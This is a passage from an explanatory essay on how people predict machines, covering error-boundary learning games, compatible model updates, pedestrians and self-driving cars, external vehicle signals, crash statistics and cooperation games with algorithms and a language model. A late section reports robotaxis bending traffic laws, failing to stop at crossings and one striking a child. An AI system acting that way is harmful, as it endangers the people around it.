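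Players scored higher when the boundary was simple, with Marvin failing on objects with one pair of features, such as red squares, rather than on objects with either of two pairs, such as red squares and small circles. Scores also fell as the objects gained more visible features, which gave players more possible rules to consider.

One player's record shows how slow the learning could be. Marvin failed on all small circles. After a costly mistake, the player stopped trusting it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. The player learned about those separately, slipped up on a red one again, and finally realised that colour made no difference. Most of the player's mistakes came in the first 45 rounds or so.

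Consistency mattered even more. When Marvin was wrong about 70 or 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the error pattern and never wrong about the rest, the share of players who made the right choice rose towards 100 per cent over time, although more randomness made the pattern harder to learn. When Marvin was wrong about 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15 per cent of those that didn't, the share stayed close to 50 per cent throughout.

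Randomness alone doesn't explain this, because someone who knew the pattern could have been right 85 per cent of the time. The scattered errors seem to have kept people from finding the pattern. The payments may also have contributed. Accepting a label outside the pattern now earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16) instead of 4, so players had little to gain by trusting Marvin even there.

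Each version of the game had only 25 players, and Bansal and colleagues left out the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying. They may also have removed some who tried and failed to learn, which would make the boundaries look easier to learn than they were.

Seven years later, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still notes that little research has compared different patterns of error. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) compares two of them in a simulated task of preventing drone collisions, using one warning system that tended to miss dangers and another that tended to give false alarms. Trust fell by similar amounts with both. But people adapted to the kind of mistake the system made, acting on warnings more readily when it was prone to misses and relying on the absence of a warning more readily when it was prone to false alarms.

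Another approach is to train a machine to sort things as people do, so that it should make its mistakes where people already expect them. In *Latent Space Alignment Using Adversarially Guided Self-Play*, Tucker, Zhou and Shah trained software to represent its inputs the same way its partner does. For example, if the partner sorts handwritten digits into odd and even, the software learns to do so too. In a simple case, eight examples from the partner were enough. Tucker and colleagues report that laypeople could anticipate the successes and failures of machines trained this way. Chatbots are a harder case because they combine superhuman performance on some tasks with brittle failures on others, as Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) point out in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*.

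### Updates

An update can move a boundary after people have learned it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) reports experiments on this with the same game. Marvin was at first right 80 per cent of the time. An update partway through made it more accurate, but players did better afterwards only if the update was compatible with what they had learned. If it was incompatible, they did worse than before.

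One measure of compatibility is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. The table applies the payments from the first set of experiments to a hypothetical player who has learned the original boundary perfectly and keeps playing the same way after the update.

| Version of Marvin | Accuracy (%) | Compatibility (%) | Average earnings per object (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
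| Original | 80 | – | 3.2 |
| Update with errors only where the original also failed | 85 | 100 | 3.2 |
| Update with two-thirds of its errors in new places | 85 | 87.5 | 1.2 |

After the incompatible update, the player still accepts 80 of every 100 labels, but 10 of those are now wrong. After the compatible update, the player loses nothing and can earn slightly more by noticing where Marvin has improved.

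In the experiments, the disruption faded as players learned the new boundary. They lost only a few cents while relearning, but the porter would have to relearn the delivery robot's behavior by nearly colliding with it.

Developers can make updates more compatible by penalising new mistakes more heavily during training, though this usually lowers accuracy somewhat. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) aims to reduce that loss by adapting the update to each user, because different people rely on a system in different situations. Results were uneven. In one test, one method improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 72 per cent for one group of users but worsened it by 21 per cent for another. Personalised updates suit an adviser better than a robot in a public corridor, which has to be predictable to everyone who walks past.

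### Machines that keep learning

Updates happen on particular dates, and makers can announce them, but a robot capable of open-ended learning may change a little every day, because it acquires new knowledge and skills throughout its working life. In one approach that van Lier and colleagues describe, the robot generates its own reward signals for novelty, surprise or growing competence, which lead it to discover new goals and learn how to reach them. Most robots today serve a specific purpose and have much less freedom. Open-ended learning could help a robot cope with vague instructions and unfamiliar places that its designers could not have prepared it for in detail.

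The same freedom causes the functional parameters to drift. The robot uses its wheels and gripper in ways it did not last month, so its repertoire grows. It responds differently to the same trolley because it has learned something since, which looks like inconsistency to the porter. It may develop habits that act like modes but have no name or indicator lamp. It stops failing in places where it has practised and sometimes starts failing in new ones. Its form stays the same, so the porter can see no reason to expect anything different.

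How well the porter can anticipate the robot depends on how fast it changes compared with how fast he learns. Suppose he needs five encounters to relearn its behaviour after each change. His knowledge is then out of date for a tenth of his encounters if the robot changes every 50, and for half of them if it changes every ten. If it changes every five or fewer, he never catches up, and his long experience may leave him worse off than a cautious visitor with no expectations.

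*Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) observes that studies have typically treated people as static recipients of an AI's recommendations, although people's mental models change as they use the AI. An experiment that measures the porter's predictions once, with a robot that never changes, can't show whether he would keep up with a robot that changes.

Some predictions stay accurate even as a machine learns and its behavior changes. A robot without a gripper can't learn to grip, and practice won't let it move faster than its motors allow or reach farther than its arm. Its purpose also limits where people are likely to meet it, as van Lier and colleagues note, though not what it will have learned by then. If a machine never stops learning, its physical limits may be the only thing the porter knows about it that stays reliable without relearning.

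## How do people anticipate self-driving vehicles in traffic?

Strangers in traffic have always had to coordinate without a common goal, so pedestrians who meet a self-driving car can draw on their experience with ordinary cars. They know what cars are for, roughly how quickly they stop and who has right of way. But they can no longer rely on a driver's glance or wave to settle doubtful cases. Researchers have studied the effects of this change in virtual reality, on public streets and in crash records, making traffic the best-documented case of people anticipating machines that do not share their goals.

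### Distance, speed and braking

Pedestrians watch how far away a car is and how fast it is going, when it starts to brake and how hard, and where it looks likely to stop. Much of this fits into one quantity, the time to arrival. This is the distance to the crossing point, *d*, divided by the car's speed, *v*. In other words, it is the time the car would take to arrive if it kept to its present speed:

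$$\tau = \frac{d}{v}$$

Amann, Probst and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model*, also use the rate at which this time changes. For a car braking at a rate *b*, it is

$$\frac{d\tau}{dt} = \frac{bd}{v^2} - 1$$

At constant speed *b* is zero, so the rate is −1, and the car's arrival gets one second closer every second. If the car brakes steadily at *v*²/2*d*, it stops exactly at the crossing point, and the formula gives a rate of −0.5 until it stops. A rate between −1 and −0.5 means the car is slowing but will still be moving when it reaches the pedestrian unless it brakes harder.

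Suppose the porter is waiting to cross a road when a car is 30 metres away, travelling at 10 metres per second. If it keeps that speed, it will reach the crossing point in three seconds. To stop there, it must brake at 10²/(2 × 30), or about 1.7 metres per second squared.

| Seconds from now | Constant speed: distance (m) | Constant speed: time to arrival (s) | Braking to stop: distance (m) | Braking to stop: time to arrival (s) |
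|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 3.0 | 30 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 20 | 2.0 | 20.8 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.0 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

After one second, the braking car is less than a metre behind where it would otherwise have been. Its speed has changed more noticeably, but people are not very good at judging how a car is slowing. *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (Lau, Jipp and Oehl, 2022) reviews research in which people noticed braking sooner when the car braked harder. It also describes a bias that makes people expect a large vehicle to arrive sooner than a small one, even when both would arrive at the same time.

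The last column of the table helps explain why people so often wait. If the porter thinks three seconds is too short to cross and the car brakes just hard enough to stop, the gap will not get longer until the car has stopped. Amann and colleagues therefore describe crossing as a decision in two stages. While the car is far away, people decide based on how soon it will arrive. Those who turn down the gap then wait for clear signs that the car is giving way.

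In a model by Amann and colleagues, a pedestrian who looks once at a car's time to arrival has a 50 per cent chance of accepting a five-second gap but only an 8 per cent chance of accepting a three-second one. If the pedestrian instead judges by how quickly that time is changing, the chance is 7 per cent for a car at constant speed, 15 per cent for one braking just hard enough to stop and 30 per cent for one braking twice as hard. Amann and colleagues chose these curves to fit earlier studies approximately, and tested their method only in simulation. Still, a car may be easier to anticipate if it brakes early and firmly, as if to stop well short of the crossing.

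### Is it slowing for me?

Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?*, tested whether pedestrians can tell if a car is braking for them or for something else. Thirty people in virtual-reality headsets stood beside a single-lane road, with cars queuing at a red light 34 metres to their left. Two more cars approached from the right at 13.4 metres per second, three seconds apart, and participants could cross between them if they felt comfortable.

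As the first car passed, the second began to brake from 40 metres away. In 24 of every 30 trials, it braked at 2.43 metres per second squared and stopped three metres short of the participant's path. In the other six, it braked at 1.52 metres per second squared, drove past and joined the queue. By the formula above, the time to arrival at first changed at a rate of about −0.46 when the car was giving way and −0.66 when it was not, so participants who could see the difference could have used it to tell whether the car would stop.

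In 41 to 47 per cent of trials, people set off as soon as the gap opened, before they could have learned much from the braking. When the car was giving way and showed no signal, another 35 per cent of crossings began only once it had stopped or nearly stopped. The remaining 21 per cent began in between, when people still had to predict what the car would do. That figure was 11 per cent when the car was heading for the queue. So pedestrians could tell to some extent whether the car was giving way or heading for the queue, but most of them crossed at moments when they did not need to make that distinction.

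Hesitation was dangerous in this experiment. The car that did not give way reached the crossing point about 3.8 seconds after it began to brake, still travelling at 7.6 metres per second. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second needed three seconds to cross the lane, so they had less than a second to decide whether to go. Lee and colleagues excluded one participant, whom the car hit in 17 of 18 such trials. That person may not have taken the task seriously, but if they did, excluding them makes pedestrians look better at avoiding the car than they are.

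### Driverless cars on real streets

Some of the earliest field evidence came from *Ghost Driver*, a study that Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues ran on the Stanford University campus in the winter of 2015. They made a human-driven car look self-driving by disguising the driver as a car seat and adding dummy sensors. They filmed 67 people who encountered the car, 49 at a pedestrian crossing and 18 at a traffic circle. Of the 30 people they interviewed, 26 believed that the car was driving itself.

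Only two of the 67 people clearly avoided walking in front of the car. Both did so on a day when the driver deliberately approached faster, stopped later and briefly started again after a full stop. Other people hesitated when the car restarted, and some looked for a driver. One pedestrian waited to see what the car would do, started to cross, and stopped again when it moved.

Rothenbücher and colleagues concluded that people can manage without a sign from the driver, as they already do at night when they cannot see one. But the hidden driver was human, so people's ordinary expectations of human driving were mostly correct. The study shows that pedestrians can cope with a car that appears to have no driver, but not how well they can predict a car driven by software. It also took place on a campus in Silicon Valley, where people might be unusually relaxed about such a car.

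In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) took 33 people to a zebra crossing without traffic lights, in an area where commercial robotaxis operate. For 20 minutes, each participant crossed as often as they safely could among robotaxis, ordinary cars, buses and trucks. One robotaxi, supplied by Pony AI, drove past repeatedly with a safety driver who never intervened.

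Participants trusted self-driving cars more afterwards. People who reported making more careless mistakes as pedestrians trusted the cars more, and so did those who were less inclined to yield to traffic. Chang and colleagues think this is because the cars always responded safely to such behaviour, so these people saw more evidence that the cars would stop. (The same evidence could encourage them to exploit cars that always yield.)

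The researchers measured trust but did not ask anyone to predict what a car would do next. They also had no comparison group that crossed only in front of human drivers. Because the cars never failed, the most careless pedestrians may have ended up the most confident, without learning when a robotaxi might not stop for them. Crash figures don't show how well pedestrians predict the cars either. The robotaxi company Waymo reports 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than its benchmark for human drivers, but this could be because the cars are good at avoiding people who predict wrongly.

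### Lights and text on the outside of the car

Many designers want to replace the driver's wave with a signal on the outside of the car, such as a band of light, a line of text or a zebra crossing projected onto the road. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon, 2026) reports that a decade of proposals has produced no standard. It also cites de Winter and Dodou, who reviewed the arguments for and against such signals and reached no final conclusion.

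Supporters of external signals on self-driving cars point out that people like them and feel safer with them. *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) put 40 people through 18 short scenes in virtual reality, as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. In half of the scenes, the self-driving car had a cyan light band that blinked when it was giving way. Nobody explained the band to the participants. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated how safe they felt at 1.62 with the band and 0.64 without it. The band also raised their ratings of how understandable and predictable the car was, from 3.11 to 3.93 out of 5.

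The effect on behaviour was much less consistent. With the light band, drivers entered the junction about 1.3 seconds sooner, but cyclists entered about 1.4 seconds later, and the time pedestrians waited before stepping into the road did not change significantly. The car with the light always gave way, so the signal was never wrong. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people feel more confident with a signal, but not the claim that pedestrians cross faster.

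People understood text without training, unlike other signals, in a virtual-reality study by de Clercq and colleagues, cited by Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon. *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested text that also showed the car's level of certainty. In the study, 26 people encountered a car on a virtual street at night. The car either braked steadily and displayed "Pedestrian Detected" and a figure of 90 or 20 per cent, or had no such text and expressed its uncertainty by slowing, speeding up and slowing again. People found the text clearer and preferred it, while the uneven braking confused them.

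This result favors text over strange driving, since the car with the text also braked normally. But the car stopped every time, whether the display showed 90% or 20%, so a pedestrian who took the percentage as the chance of the car stopping would have been badly calibrated. Luo and colleagues meant it as the car's confidence in its reading of the pedestrian, but they did not explain this to participants beforehand.

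Critics say that a car's movement already gives pedestrians most of the information they need, and that a signal can distract them from it. Lee and colleagues' experiment supports the claim about distraction. In two of its three conditions, the second car showed either a slowly pulsing light band or flashing headlights whenever it began to brake, whatever the reason. The table gives the share of trials in which people started to cross while the car was between 6 and 39 metres away.

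| Signal | Car giving way (%) | Car slowing for the traffic light (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 11 |
| Pulsing light band | 21 | 7 |
| Flashing headlights | 34 | 17 |

A signal that is equally likely in both cases should not change anyone's belief about which case it is. The light band, which was new to participants and not explained to them, made no significant difference. But British drivers commonly flash their headlights to mean "after you", although the official Highway Code does not endorse it, and participants responded to the flashing headlights as if they meant that. Of the 14 collisions in the experiment, 11 happened with the flashing headlights. Thirteen happened in the first two of the three blocks of trials, so people may have learned to be more careful, but on a real road a pedestrian could be killed before learning this.

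An unfamiliar light on a vehicle can mislead people even after they have learned what it means. Lau and colleagues taught 149 people that a pulsing light band meant a vehicle was giving way, then showed them online videos of an approaching car or bus. In some videos the light pulsed but the vehicle kept going at 30 kilometres per hour. Each video stopped when the vehicle was 11 metres away, or 1.3 seconds at that speed. When the car kept going, people's willingness to cross averaged 1.89 out of 7 with no light and 3.55 with the false one. The second score was not much lower than the 3.96 for a car that braked without a light.

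Participants gave these ratings while seated, and people may pay more attention to movement when a real car is coming. Lau and colleagues cite a test by Dey and colleagues in which pedestrians relied mainly on a real vehicle's movement when its light contradicted that movement. They also cite a field study by Clamann and colleagues in which a display did not change people's willingness to cross, although participants said it was helpful. However, Lee and colleagues describe an earlier simulator experiment in which about 30 per cent of pedestrians who had got used to a reliable signal collided with the car when it signalled but did not yield.

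*A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the results vary. In the study, 40 students watched videos of an approaching car with different patterns of moving light. The patterns affected their decisions mainly when the car was far away or driving at a constant speed. Once the car was braking, they relied mostly on the braking. Signals therefore have the most influence when people have the least other information, which is when a signal could be most useful but also when people are least likely to notice that it is false.

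Xiao and colleagues also review practical objections to text. People have to look at it for longer than at a flashing light, they may not be able to read it from far enough away, and a static message does not show whom it is for. On a busy street, if a car displays "walk" to one pedestrian, another may take it as permission to step in front of a different car.

On the present evidence, supporters are right that signals make people more comfortable, but critics have the better case on safety. The most defensible signal would come on only when the car is already braking hard enough to stop, so that the light matches the movement. It would then show pedestrians that the car has detected them, which movement alone often leaves unclear. Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon's results are compatible with this. On their 223-item questionnaire, a combination of deliberately designed movement and well-placed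 text scored best. However, the scores depend on which qualities they chose to count, and they acknowledge that researchers know too little about how quickly people learn what signals mean.

### Drivers behind self-driving cars

Drivers who follow a self-driving car have to predict when it will brake. If both cars can brake equally hard, the driver behind needs a gap at least as long as the distance they cover while reacting. At 15 metres per second, with a reaction time of one second, that is 15 metres. If the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the rear car at only 6, the driver behind needs almost five metres more. A driver who sees a red light ahead is ready for the front car to slow. If it stops for something a human driver would have ignored, the driver behind may take longer to react and the gap may be too short.

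Early crash reports seemed to show that drivers often ran into self-driving vehicles because they did not expect them to brake suddenly. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reports that 62 per cent of crashes involving automated test vehicles in California from 2014 to 2019 were rear-end collisions. In *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021), the share was 59 per cent when such vehicles were driving themselves and 40 per cent when a human was driving them. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes 16 rear-end events, two of them simulated, and in 15 of the 16 another vehicle ran into the Waymo. But in eight of the actual collisions the Waymo had stopped or was slowing gradually for traffic or a signal, so sudden braking does not explain those.

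One type of crash's share of the total is also a poor guide to risk, because it rises whenever other types become rarer. To find out whether drivers hit self-driving cars unusually often, researchers have to count collisions per mile and correct for differences in reporting. Until June 2025, federal rules made companies report almost any contact with a self-driving vehicle, whereas human drivers report fewer than half of their crashes to the police.

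Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made both corrections for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They read the companies' descriptions of incidents from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the side. They rated only 22 per cent of the incidents as at least a "maybe". They then compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways, which the driverless cars did not use. Smart Cities Dive reports the resulting rates as 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68 per cent lower.

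Per mile, the Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often. If human drivers had 100 crashes over some distance and were rear-ended in 20 of them, then with Teoh and colleagues' reductions, Waymos would have 32 crashes over the same distance and be rear-ended in 12. The share of crashes in which the vehicle was rear-ended would rise from 20 to almost 38 per cent, although the number would fall.

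The 40 per cent figure is less certain than it looks. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 reportable driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, and only some of those were rear-end collisions. Results for all crashes together ranged from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the data covered few miles. Judging which incidents count is also subjective. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), a separate analysis of 56.7 million miles, found lower rates for most types of crash, but ScienceBlog reports that it also showed a slight increase in Phoenix in other vehicles hitting Waymos from behind.

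Most companies do not publish their mileage, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares crash counts instead of per-mile rates. It divides the number of more serious rear-end crashes in which a self-driving vehicle struck another vehicle by the number in which another vehicle struck it. For human drivers the ratio is 1. For driverless vehicles from all American operators it was 0.121, meaning they struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. Teoh and colleagues' reductions imply a similar ratio, 0.09/0.60 = 0.15, if the human ratio is again 1. Their per-mile figures also show that other drivers did not hit Waymos more often than usual, so the imbalance comes mainly from how rarely Waymos hit the car in front.

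Jang's method estimates how much vehicles are on the road from how often others hit them. If self-driving cars brake abruptly and are hit more often as a result, the method makes them look safer than they are. To check for this bias, Jang compared how often vehicles in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact. The figure was 52 per cent for self-driving vehicles and 65 per cent for human-driven ones, which Jang sees as no sign of the bias. But a car hit while braking hard is still moving, so the check would miss many of the crashes that abrupt braking causes.

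None of these records show what the driver behind expected. People may be learning how self-driving cars brake, or the cars may be braking early and gently enough that drivers who predict them badly still have time to stop. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to measure how quickly following drivers react when a self-driving car slows for a reason those drivers cannot see.

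## What happens when the person and the machine want incompatible things?

A driver can follow a self-driving car across town without either delaying the other, but a porter and a delivery robot that meet at a doorway can't both go through first. Game theorists call this kind of conflict chicken, after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

Suppose going first is worth 1 to the porter if the robot yields and −10 if it does not, and waiting is worth 0. Suppose also that the robot's software scores the robot's outcomes the same way. In each cell of the table, the porter's payoff comes first.

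| | Robot waits | Robot goes |
|---|---|---|
| Porter waits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Porter goes | 1, 0 | −10, −10 |

As in the earlier doorway calculation, the porter's choice depends on *p*, the probability that the robot yields. With these payoffs, going is worth 11*p* − 10 on average, so the porter can expect to gain from it only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

Now suppose everyone in the hospital knows that the robot always yields. The porter goes first every time and gets 1, while the robot gets 0. On a busy morning, the medicines may not reach the ward until the trolleys stop coming. The robot loses because people know it will give way, not just because they can predict what it will do. A robot that never yielded would be just as predictable, but it would always win against anyone who knew this. No hospital could use it, though, because it would run into visitors who didn't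 know.

Making the robot slightly unreliable is a bad remedy. If it yielded at random in 90 per cent of meetings, a porter who knew this would wait, because going would be worth −0.1. There would be no collisions, but both would usually stand waiting. If engineers raised the figure to 92 per cent, going would be worth 0.12, so the porter would go every time and 8 per cent of meetings would end in a collision.

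Taking turns works better, since each side then averages 0.5 per meeting. A rule that whoever arrives first goes first would have much the same effect. But if the robot brakes for anyone who breaks the rule, the porter's only reason to follow it is politeness.

### Do people exploit machines that cooperate?

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people extend such manners to machines. Participants in the United States played a single round of an economic game for small sums of money, knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as people did in the same game. Participants also predicted what their partner would do.

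| Game | Expected a human to cooperate (%) | Expected the AI to cooperate (%) | Cooperated with a human (%) | Cooperated with the AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 67 | 70 | 69 | 56 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59 | 52 | 49 | 36 |
| Trust, moving second | 79 | 83 | 75 | 34 |
| Stag Hunt | 78 | 79 | 86 | 80 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. In the Trust game, the second player knows that the first has cooperated, and can either leave both with 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. In Stag Hunt, by contrast, a player who defects against a cooperative partner earns less than by cooperating. It was the only one of the four games in which people did not treat the AI significantly worse.

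People did not expect significantly different behavior from the AI than from other people in any game. They mostly expected the AI to cooperate, but exploited it more readily than they would a person. They also felt guilty about exploiting people but not about exploiting the AI. So helping people predict a cooperative machine will not by itself make them treat it fairly.

The stakes in this version of chicken differed greatly from those at the doorway. Giving way earned 70 points if the partner also gave way and 20 if not, while pushing on earned 100 or nothing. Pushing on therefore earned more on average whenever the partner was more than 40 per cent likely to give way. Since both kinds of partner did so about 69 per cent of the time, pushing on averaged 69 points and giving way about 55. The experiment shows that Americans hold back less for a machine when they can lose only points in a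 crash, but it doesn't show that they would risk an injury.

The habit isn't universal either. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues ran two of the games with 600 people in Japan. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 42 per cent cooperated with the AI and 41 per cent with a person. In the Trust game, 56 per cent of second players cooperated with the AI and 66 per cent with a person, a difference that could be due to chance. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited the AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

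### Meeting the same machine again

In a single round, the machine cannot respond to being exploited, but the porter meets the robot every day and so is playing a repeated game.

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperating with Machines*, looked for an algorithm that could cooperate with people whose interests partly conflicted with its own. They compared 25 existing algorithms and built on the best, S++. It starts with a set of strategies and a target for earnings per round. It picks a strategy that could meet the target, follows it for several rounds and then adjusts the target based on what it earned. Their new version, S#, also exchanges messages from a fixed list with its partner. It favours strategies that fit the partner's latest proposal, and its own messages describe the strategy it is following.

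Across three studies, 220 people played 472 games. In the last study, 66 people played chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a turn-taking game without knowing whether their partner was human or the algorithm S#. When players couldn't exchange messages, pairs seldom settled into cooperation, whether or not one of them was S#. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation in both kinds of pair. Two copies of S# did better than two people, because S# usually did what it proposed and did not abandon cooperation once it was working, while many people broke their proposals or abandoned cooperation.

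Participants in that study did not know they were playing a machine. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested what happens when they do. The researchers had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with either a person or the bot S++. They told about half of them the truth about their partner and the rest the opposite. People cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with the bot and 41 per cent with a human. But believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the bot's advantage. Telling another 190 people that they would get better results by treating the bot like a human made no difference.

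These algorithms are old, and S++ could not talk. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) repeated the test with a language model, GPT-5.2, and told participants what it was. Between March and June 2026, 234 people each played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. After every round there was an 80 per cent chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average.

| Partner | Chat | Rounds in which participants cooperated (%) |
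|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round only | 84 |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85 |
| Another person | Before every round | about 77 |

People cooperated with the machine at least as much as with each other when they could chat. The comparison is imperfect because the human pairs chatted for 40 seconds at a time instead of 120 and played at a different university. The experiment also had no human pairs without chat, so it can't show whether the penalty that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found would apply to a silent language model.

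Anwar and Georgalos suggest that one conversation was enough because GPT-5.2 was predictable. It almost always opened by cooperating, followed the rule it stated and rarely defected first. Unlike the robot that always yields, GPT-5.2 also retaliated. Its play best fit tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the partner's previous move.

In the experiment, mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points per round and mutual defection 17, while a player who defected against a cooperator earned 37. Against tit-for-tat, someone who always cooperates earns an average of 5 × 30 = 150 points per game. Someone who always defects earns 37 once and then 17 in each of the other four rounds, or 105 in total. If the machine always cooperated, always defecting would earn 5 × 37 = 185. People who can predict a machine perfectly, including how it will respond to exploitation, may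 therefore still be unable to exploit it.

Even so, without chat, about 40 per cent of participants played as if their strategy was always to defect, while almost none did with chat.

The delivery robot can't copy this approach exactly, because continuing forward after the porter has cut in could injure someone. It would need a harmless way to retaliate, such as stopping in the doorway for ten seconds so that both lose time.

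### When software removes the risk of a crash

Two drivers who meet on a narrow road often take turns giving way because neither wants to crash. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, tested how driving assistance affects this habit. They recruited 300 people online and paired them to drive small robot cars by remote control towards each other on a single-lane track. In each of ten rounds, drivers earned up to $1.50 for reaching the far end quickly, and nothing if they crashed. Leaving the road to let the other car pass cut a car's speed by 75 per cent.

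A clear run is worth *b* to a driver, and swerving reduces that by *c*, so a driver who swerves gets *b* − *c*. Two drivers who both go straight get 0. Some pairs had cars with autosteering, which swerved automatically at the last moment, so two drivers who both went straight got *b* − *c*\* each, where *c*\* is the loss from the automatic swerve. If *c*\* is no greater than *c*, going straight is never worse than swerving, so neither driver has a selfish reason to give way. Other cars had autobraking, which stopped them once but left the drivers to decide who would move aside.

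| Assistance | Rounds in which drivers took turns, without messages (%) | Rounds in which drivers took turns, with messages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 24.7 |
| Autobraking | 7.3 | 32.0 |
| Autosteering | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 5.3 | 5.3 |

The only messages were "Go ahead" and "Thank you", but they helped a great deal when the drivers still had to work out who would go first. With autosteering, drivers rarely sent them. In an additional experiment, turn-taking remained impaired after the researchers switched autosteering off.

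Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues followed this up in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (2025), with 240 people driving either real miniature cars or virtual ones. Again, nobody with autosteering took turns, and the share of purely self-interested driving rose from 19 to 67 per cent. Autosteering still improved drivers' results overall because it prevented crashes.

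These experiments are only indirect evidence about the porter and the robot, because both drivers were human. But a robot with reliable brakes changes the doorway encounter in a similar way. It removes the −10 from the porter's side of the table, so the porter no longer has a selfish reason to wait.

### Do pedestrians take advantage of robotaxis?

In 2018 the urban planner Adam Millard-Ball applied the same reasoning to pedestrian crossings. His game-theoretic model suggested that pedestrians would be able to act with impunity around self-driving cars, because the cars would be programmed to avoid risk. City centres might become better places to walk, but the cars would be slow, which might discourage people from using them.

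Others have since repeated the warning. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an opinion piece, argues that fines and separate lanes are impractical and that cities should make it shameful to cut in front of a robotaxi. In LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, the philosopher Ophelia Deroy, who worked on the 2021 exploitation experiments, says self-driving cars will cause traffic jams if nobody lets them in.

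People in California have had plenty of opportunity to learn, as weekly Waymo robotaxi trips there rose from 25,000 in 2024 to almost 300,000 by March 2026, according to Lorinc, a journalist writing in *Western City*. Some field evidence fits the forecast. In the zebra-crossing robotaxi experiment described earlier, the people least inclined to yield to traffic came to trust the cars more.

But the forecast assumes the cars will always yield, and they do not. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that a *Washington Post* columnist recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to use a marked crossing in San Francisco. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?*, Waymo said its cars estimate whether a person is about to cross, and may not stop if the cars alongside don't.

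*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that Waymos, which used to let other drivers go first at stop signs, now also bend traffic laws and show less patience with pedestrians. Millard-Ball's model helps explain why a company might want this change. If the harm of being hit is 1,000 times the benefit of crossing sooner, stepping out is worthwhile only if the car is more than 99.9 per cent likely to stop, so a car that drove on once in a hundred times would deter any pedestrian who knew this.

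Many pedestrians won't know how likely a driverless car is to wait for them. Someone who learned in 2024 that Waymos always wait could easily be wrong now, and no one can work out a figure like 99.9 per cent from their own few crossings. Pedestrians also can't count on a car stopping in time. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by American transport-safety investigators, describes how an unoccupied Waymo struck a nine-year-old who was crossing between junctions in a school zone in Santa Monica.

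These reports are about what the cars do. To test the forecast about pedestrians, researchers would have to compare how often people cut in front of robotaxis and in front of ordinary cars on the same streets.

### When the machine also predicts the person

So far, the robot at the doorway has had a fixed chance of yielding. A robot that predicts the porter would instead choose the way the porter does, going whenever it judged the porter more than 91 per cent likely to wait. It would yield to a porter who waits 90 per cent of the time but go ahead of one who waits 95 per cent of the time, so either porter's accurate account of the robot's behaviour could mislead the other.

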